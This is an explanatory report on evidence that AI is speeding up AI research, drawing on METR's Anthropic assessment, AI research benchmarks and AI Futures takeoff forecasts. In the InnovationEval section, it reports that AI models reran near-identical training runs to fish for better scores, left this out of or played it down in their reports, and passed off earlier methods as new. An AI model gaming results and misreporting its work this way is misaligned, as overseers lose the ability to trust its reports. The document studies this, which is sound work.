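According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggest that the ECI shows no matching break because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but it would explain why a large improvement in loss needn't produce an equally large one in ability.

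### Computing power and algorithms at Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, needed fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

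This matters for takeoff because AI researchers could improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But they may still need chips to do so. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Algorithmic progress also includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times a year, well below the sixfold estimate for algorithms as a whole. Their largest training runs used 10^19 calculations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, and they tested only pretraining. Much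 of the progress at the frontier may therefore come from secret methods, later stages of training, or ideas that help only large models.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The most direct evidence of AI's own contribution comes from inside Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

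Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the public calculation, which uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

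Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise hadn't changed, which one could argue from public models alone. The commenter dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The distinction matters because a steeper slope, unlike a one-time jump, keeps adding to progress.

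METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The estimated speed-up therefore comes mainly from people working with AI rather than from AI running the research.

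Readers can't check the reasons for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

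METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic's own view was close to METR's, at least in private. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),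 found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What staff and developers report

Surveys of Anthropic employees provide another estimate of AI's contribution. In these surveys, the estimated uplift to coding rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Lifland and colleagues measure growth in the part above 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. That part grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. They lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure, was above Anthropic's usual trend.

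The employees probably overestimate the uplift, as Lifland and colleagues accept. A constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the growth rate much, but one that grew as staff became more enthusiastic would. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Reporting on its own survey, METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. It asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced, because someone may use AI to do many tasks that weren't worth doing before.

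*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, considers what a literal 4x gain across all research work would mean. AI would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

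Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated the uplift to research if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. The true figure could be higher if AI also helps with other work, and lower if the extra code is verbose or unimportant.

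METR's study of software developers, which timed them on tasks with and without AI, found a much smaller speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x in early 2026. METR (2026) thinks this is probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and they may be the people it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up had grown.

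| Evidence | What AI speeds up | Period | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's developer study | Coding | Early 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff survey | Coding | April 2026 | 4 |
| METR's calculation from lines of code | Research labour | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.83 |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Overall progress, all causes | October 2026 | About 2 |

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the rows don't all measure the same thing and the developer study covers people outside Anthropic before they had Mythos Preview. The figures still leave a wide range for how much AI helped even with coding in spring 2026.

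### Why 1.7x faster progress needs much more than 1.7x faster staff

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that METR's figures imply AI is speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. One way to get this number is to treat the factors as multiplying, so that 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November.

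To speed up overall progress that much, AI must speed up researchers far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this in two steps. Progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which hasn't accelerated, so software has to improve more than 1.7 times as fast to make up the difference. Software progress in turn needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't change, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Let s be the share of growth in effective compute that normally comes from software, and a the overall speed-up. Then

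speed-up of software = (a − (1 − s)) / s

labour uplift = (speed-up of software)²

| Share of growth from software | Software speed-up needed for 1.7x overall | Labour uplift needed | Overall speed-up if labour uplift is only 1.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.4 | 5.8 | 1.15 |
| Two thirds | 2.05 | 4.2 | 1.20 |
| All | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.30 |

Staff who are 1.7 times as productive would therefore make overall progress only 15% to 30% faster. Kaplan's figures support the lower rows, because they suggest algorithms matter more than outsiders thought. But even the last row requires nearly a threefold uplift.

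Cotra makes the same calculation for a full doubling of progress and gets a labour uplift of about fourfold to ninefold. She then raises it to perhaps tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner and researchers need ever more help to keep up the new pace. A tenfold uplift in her sense means each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than giving them nine assistants. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure, which is encouraging for her argument, but it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts.

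METR's central estimate, if right, also weakens the most pessimistic view of experiments as a bottleneck. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research effort could at most double, which isn't enough for the software speed-ups in the first two rows of the table. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the speed-up rules out such strong bottlenecks, although a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. But at the low end of METR's range, the necessary software speed-up is well under two, so the pessimistic view could still be right.

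### A lasting acceleration or a one-time gain

The blogger nostalgebraist gives AI a much smaller role in his explanation. After METR's report came out, he pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it once did. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, which most people attribute to reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later.

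METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so its judgement deserves some weight. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because reinforcement learning could have started Anthropic's acceleration and AI labour could have kept it going as the initial benefit faded. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without the redacted evidence.

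Davidson thinks that even people who doubt that AI labour caused the faster progress should become more confident in an intelligence explosion. If it didn't, research effort must produce more progress than they thought, which also strengthens the feedback loop. That seems right if the higher returns last, but a single discovery such as reinforcement learning for reasoning can raise the pace for a few years without making the next discovery easier.

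The acceleration before minimal AGI affects the later gaps only if it continues afterward. Legg expects the step from minimal to full AGI to take three to six years. Suppose that is how long it would take at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

| Pace after minimal AGI | A three-year gap becomes | A six-year gap becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the old pace | 3 years | 6 years |
| Steady at twice the old pace | 1.5 years | 3 years |
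| Twice the old pace at first, then doubling every year | 1.0 year | 1.6 years |

The first row describes a one-time gain that has run out. It would bring minimal AGI and full AGI forward by the same amount, so the gap between them wouldn't change. In the second row, a single improvement has permanently raised the pace, with or without help from AI. Only the last row requires AI to keep speeding up its own development. Legg may already have allowed for some acceleration in his estimate, in which case the second and third rows include it twice.

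All three rows are also based on the assumption that the abilities AI still lacks for full AGI will improve as fast as benchmark scores do. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and says the link to broader ability is uncertain.

Data from the next year should help to distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic only got the benefit of reinforcement learning late, its pace should level off at about twice the old one, and there is no reason to expect OpenAI to speed up again. If AI labour is the main cause, both companies should keep accelerating as their models improve, unless experiments become the bottleneck. If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's pretraining loss should fall more slowly once the backlog of research is used up.

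## Tests of whether AI can do AI research

A short gap after minimal AGI usually depends on AI taking over all of AI research, including choosing what to try, because otherwise people would soon be the slowest part of the process. Better choices could also make up for a shortage of chips, so *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste, treats taste as a multiplier on computing power. In 2026 several groups tested whether AI can do this kind of work, and their results differ widely.

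### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI can invent a training method as good as one that people recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The method to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a language model learns to program by reinforcement learning, it usually gets only one score per attempt, such as whether the code passed its tests. SDPO also shows the model the error messages and trains it towards what it would have written if it had seen them beforehand.

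GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, implement it, analyse the results and repeat until they succeeded or gave up. The score is the improvement of the AI's method over a strong earlier method, as a percentage of SDPO's improvement, so 100% would mean matching SDPO.

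On a generous reading, Sol's method scored 35%, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the improvements that the task allowed, the score fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to come from earlier methods that Sol had been exposed to. Fable 5 scored 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. The transcripts show that both models recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them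 out. Both reports also barely credited the earlier work behind their supposedly new methods. A human researcher would therefore have to check everything, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent SDPO themselves. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So these models had trouble making even a known idea work, which is a separate obstacle from coming up with one.

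The test has no baseline for a typical human attempt. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and nobody knows how many capable teams would find something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours. So although a score of 15% is far below a human success, a typical human attempt might not score much higher.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Unlike InnovationEval, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research questions with no number to improve. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data a model receives no longer resemble the expected data.

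For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, a separate budget for GPUs and full access to the web. It had to write a conference paper, and one of the original paper's authors graded it.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU servers and produced complete papers, although the team had to fix one fault in the software around the model. Nine of the 11 coauthors who had made predictions had expected errors that the agents couldn't get past. But the research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

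Both agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original researchers' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

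AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same faults. In about 15 rounds, the agents' internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but they needed to rethink the project. They also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool that recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another test of AI-written papers, likewise concluded that researchers can't trust this tool on its own. The paper also concluded that computing power isn't the bottleneck, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

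To check that the software around the model wasn't the problem, the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly. It did find a more realistic dataset but made no new contribution either.

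Two rejections are weak evidence of how often AI fails. If AI could write an acceptable paper half the time, both attempts would fail one time in four. NeurIPS also rejects about three quarters of the papers people submit. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the organisers had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They acknowledge that this view could have affected how they designed and interpreted the tests. But neither paper was close to acceptance, and the detailed logs of how the agents went wrong are more informative than the scores.

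Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those limits may also explain part of Fable 5's low score in InnovationEval.

### Research taste

Poor research taste seems to explain much of what went wrong in both experiments. Yet according to the AI Futures Project, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, matched "expert humans" in preliminary results from an evaluation of research taste that P-Zero Research is developing. These results cover tasks with checkable answers. For example, an AI might have to predict which of several changes to a model will reduce its error most, which can be checked by running them all. AI Futures doesn't report how many tasks there were, who the experts were or how close the scores were. The result led Eli Lifland of AI Futures to expect AI's research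 taste to improve faster than he had previously thought.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement on questions that no experiment had settled. AI models saw 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and were asked which proposal in each pair was better. The right answer was whichever one experienced researchers preferred after discussing their disagreements. Human experts would agree with that answer an estimated 77% of the time, while Fable 5 did so 60% of the time and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about plus or minus ten points, so Fable 5 was probably worse than the experts but only just distinguishable from guessing.

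Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at maximum effort, so more reasoning seems to help. A commenter on the *TASTE* post estimated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the AI had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion.

Anthropic made a similar comparison using its own researchers' work. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, reports that Opus 4.7's proposal for the next step in a real research session beat the human's 50% of the time, and that Claude Mythos's did so 60% of the time. That would put AI slightly ahead of the people it works with. But choosing the next step in someone else's project is easier than choosing the project. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test took many sensible small steps in a direction they should have abandoned.

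### Work that a computer can check

AI does much better at speeding up the training of a small model. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. The company Prime Intellect gave AI agents a version in which they had to reduce the number of training steps by changing the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model during training. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today August 24 2026* (2026) reports that Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and a record that dozens of people had built up over months.

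So the same model scored 82% on one task and 2% on another. The speedrun's long public history of what worked may explain some of the difference, since Fable 5 may have seen part of it in training. Short training runs may also have helped. A run in the original speedrun took about 25 minutes in late 2024, and at that speed an agent could complete about 460 in eight days. Computing power doesn't explain the difference, because each speedrun attempt used at most 1,536 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for eight days), about half of what Epoch AI provided. Having a clear score doesn't explain it either, because both tasks had one.

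*An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes deep improvements to the speedrun from shallow ones. Its main example of a deep improvement is Muon, an optimizer that people developed from original research in October 2024. Muon cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI had contributed to four recent improvements, but the essay argues that people made the deepest ones. This difference may be shrinking. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, which describes a similar contest with an image-recognition model, Fable 5 added new ideas, while the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made shallow changes.

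In theoretical computer science, AI has already supplied the main idea for an important result. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 23 November 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. "Linear time" means the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network, and "deterministic" means the algorithm makes no random choices. A randomised algorithm with linear expected time had existed since the 1990s, but nobody had found a deterministic one.

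Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work. This is strong evidence that AI can produce original ideas. It is weaker evidence about research taste, because people had identified the problem as important long ago and a proof shows whether an answer is right. METR's note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that a generic prompt can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem and verifying the solution.

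### Comparing the tests

| Test | Model | Sample | How graded | Had the AI seen the answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 | One method | Automatic score | No | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Two questions | Original authors | No | Both rejected |
| Baig and colleagues | Fable 5 | 92 pairs | Agreement with experts | Unlikely | 60%, against 77% for experts |
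| P-Zero Research | Opus 5 | Not reported | Checkable answers | Not reported | Parity with experts |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Fable 5 | One task | Automatic score | Perhaps in part | 82% of the human gain |
| Spanning tree | GPT-6.2 Astra | One success | Proof | No | Solved |

Any two of these tests differ in more than one respect. P-Zero's result looks much better than Kirgis and colleagues', but it comes from both a newer model and checkable tasks. The spanning-tree algorithm comes from an even newer model, and people reported it because it was a success. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many similar problems Astra failed to solve.

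OpenRSI, an open research project, has previewed larger tests, with tasks that would use up to about 20,000 GPU-hours per run, seven times Epoch AI's compute budget. All the tasks have fixed automatic scores, so they will provide little evidence about how well AI can do open-ended work.

AIDE², a system that revises the tools and instructions of an automated research agent, made seven successive improvements during an unsupervised eight-day run, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field. The improvements also helped on tasks the system had not seen. But nobody has shown that the improved versions are better at making the next improvement, which recursive self-improvement requires. On another test, AI4AI-Bench, most agents did not change the core learning algorithm.

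The companies' own claims are bolder. OpenAI's index of self-improvement ability rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks or their weights, so the score can't be read as the share of research that AI can do. OpenAI also reported that Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said humans make fewer than 10% of decisions about direction. Those could still include most of the important decisions, since Anthropic described Claude's role as incremental work between major shifts.

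### A lasting gap or a short delay

Some of the agents' failures were basic. They exceeded the page limit, misjudged how much time they had and ignored instructions they had earlier acknowledged. Those mistakes would surprise us in an ordinary office worker, so an AI that makes them isn't a minimal AGI by Legg's definition. Developers will have to fix them to reach minimal AGI. The remaining gap to full AGI could be judgement that most people also lack, such as knowing whether a result is worth publishing or when to throw away a week's work.

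This judgement could lag for years, because research directions, unlike proofs, don't give AI a quick and reliable score to learn from. General progress may not fix this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work in November. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. If judgement keeps lagging, the step from minimal to full AGI will still have to wait for human insight.

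Those who expect only a short delay can point out that AI research is unusually easy to check. Even an open-ended project often produces a model whose performance can be measured, and developers can train AI on thousands of small projects like this. AI reviewers also identified many of the flaws in the two rejected papers. If they can tell good research from bad, their verdicts could provide the score that open-ended research lacks. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so the reviewers may just reject everything. They also accept that AI may not need to master open-ended research, since improving well-defined measures might be enough to accelerate AI development.

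Time horizons give a rough idea of how long such a delay might be. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) uses them to argue that automated AI research is near, giving a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from 40 minutes for the best model of 2024. Three months of full-time research is about 500 hours, which is 5.4 doublings from 12 hours. If horizons double every 3.5 to five months, AI would reach 500 hours 19 to 27 months after Opus 4.6, between about autumn 2027 and spring 2028. That is longer than "a delay of months" suggests, and the estimate assumes that horizons grow as fast on open-ended work as on software tasks, which are much easier to check.

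For AI research, a delay of a year or two seems more likely than a lasting gap, because newer models are doing better and developers have a strong incentive to collect the training data. The delay could be longer for full AGI, which also requires the best human judgement in fields that none of these tests covered, such as medicine and public policy.

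## Simulation models of the whole sequence

If AI's research judgement lags by a year or two, everything that depends on it comes later too, including the faster research that would produce the next AI. Estimating the combined effect requires a model that follows AI from automated coding to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has built two such models. The first accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a fictional American company develops AI with superhuman coding ability in March 2027 and superintelligence that December.

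The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

### The 2025 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated the interval separately in *Takeoff Forecast*. They started from a superhuman coder (SC), which matches a company's best coder, works 30 times as fast and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. This is a somewhat higher bar than the later Automated Coder. They also added a milestone between the best human researcher and general superintelligence, called the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). The gap between a SIAR and the company's best researcher is twice the gap between its best and median researchers.

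For each step they asked how long human researchers would need if they had no help from AI and no additional chips. They then estimated how much faster AI would make software research at the start and end of the step. Dividing the human time by the speedup gives the calendar time, except that the speedup rises along the way. If it rises by a constant percentage for each year's worth of human work, from m₁ to m₂, then H years of human work take

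calendar years = H · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the step from SAR to SIAR, H is 19 and the speedup rises from 25 to 250, so the step takes 0.3 years. The full simulation's median is also 0.3 years.

| Step | Human-only years (80% range) | Speedup, start to end | Median calendar time | Median arrival | Arrival in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
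| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | April 2028 | December 2027 |

AI would do more than a century's worth of human research in about a year. The medians for the three steps add up to nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is 13 months because any one step might be very slow. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. That range includes both a three-month takeoff and one of more than 70 years.

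The estimate of 19 human-only years depends heavily on one guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that humans would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to match its best, a 1.5-fold increase in total effort. The gap from the best researcher to SIAR is twice the gap from the median to the best, so effort has to grow 1.5-fold two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If going from the median to the best took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years, and SAR to SIAR would take about 11 months instead of less than four.

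The speedup estimates are no more reliable. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways in which fast, cheap coding would help, such as giving all the chips to the most valuable project or catching bugs before an experiment starts. They guessed a factor for each, multiplied them to get 5.8 and settled on 5. For SAR, the same method gave 417, which they thought was too high, so they used 25 because two survey-based methods gave 24 and 26. They acknowledged that the first method's failure for SAR is a reason to doubt the 5 as well.

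The surveys were small. One asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person, rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Another asked five current or former employees of leading companies to imagine 30 copies of each colleague working at 30 times normal speed. Their estimates of the speedup in progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times. These people knew the work well, but none had seen such a speedup happen. If experiments are as severe a bottleneck as the most pessimistic estimate from economists suggests, a 2,000-fold speedup on a fixed number of chips is impossible.

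### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, AI Futures replaced both this forecast and a separate model of when the superhuman coder would arrive with a single simulation. It tracks computing power, human labour, and AI's coding ability and research taste, and runs many times with different assumptions.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC). The original version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the task length an AC would need to handle. It then adjusted the date for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Without that last adjustment, the trend is an ordinary exponential, and Kokotajlo's version of the model reached AC five years later, in 2034, with his other assumptions unchanged. If he also used the faster trend of recent models, it reached AC in 2030.

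In the second stage, AI writes all the code but people still choose the experiments. The stage ends with SAR. Its length depends on how much faster research goes with unlimited coding, how good AI's research taste is when it masters coding, and how quickly that taste improves. If AI's taste were close to the best human's by then, the stage would end almost at once.

Once AI does all the research, additional coding ability adds little, because the company is short of chips for experiments. Further acceleration must then come mainly from better taste in choosing experiments. If taste improves faster than good ideas run out, research keeps accelerating even with no new chips, which AI Futures calls a "taste-only singularity". In some runs, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration stops until the company gets more computing power.

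With Lifland's median assumptions, there is no such singularity. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, while in the 2025 forecast each took about 30% less time than the last. A rise in research speed from 25-fold to 2,000-fold is a little over six doublings. If the first takes two months, six doublings take about six months in the old forecast and 20 months in the new one. The actual difference between the forecasts is smaller, because the company in the new model can also keep adding chips.

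Doublings get faster in 38% of the runs, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the 2025 forecast. By coincidence, the model also gives a 38% chance that the whole takeoff is as fast as the 2025 forecast's median. The two figures measure different things, since new chips can make takeoff fast even when research taste alone couldn't.

Most of the slowdown comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. AI Futures based that estimate on how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability in other fields, while the 2025 forecast had no comparable evidence for its estimate.

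The forecast time before takeoff also got longer. With Lifland's median assumptions, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five additional years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The older timelines model implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so an AI that doubled research effort would double the rate of progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI helped.

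### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's adjustments

Both forecasters adjust the model's output. Lifland raised his modelled probability that AC to ASI would take less than a year from 26% to 30%, and that it would take less than three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, which could matter within a year. Companies could also choose research that needs fewer experiments once labour is abundant.

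Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards faster takeoffs, but he trusts the model less on takeoff than on when AC will arrive. In particular, he doubts the simulation's pattern that an early AC tends to go with a fast takeoff, which arises partly because the same assumptions speed up both. Among runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the 2025 forecast, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo thinks a late AC might bring an extremely fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated a huge number of chips by then.

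*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives median takeoff times of about two years for Lifland and about one year for Kokotajlo. Lifland's other forecasts from the same period show why subtracting median dates can mislead. His median was early 2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI, about three years later. But his median time from AC to ASI, a higher bar than TED-AI, was two years. Futures in which AI research stalls for decades push back the median TED-AI date much more than they lengthen the median gap.

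### The revisions of April and August 2026

The authors' dates for AC kept moving earlier during 2026.

| Forecaster | Median for AC, early 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Halstead | None | None | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

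The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April changes mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80%-reliability time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The medians for AC and TED-AI moved earlier by similar amounts, about a year and a half, so the revision brought takeoff forward without making it much shorter.

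For August, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date AC, by extrapolating either the growth of coding uplift or the growth of the leading AI company's revenue. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x, expected the part above 1 to double every five months, and thought an AC would need 20x. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The 3.5-month doubling time that Anthropic's staff surveys imply after adjustment would give November 2027.

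All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement seems to justify only a slight increase, since the same person guessed the threshold for each method while already holding a view about the answer. The authors said they tried not to look at results while choosing their numbers, but acknowledged that they might have been biased anyway. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his numbers.

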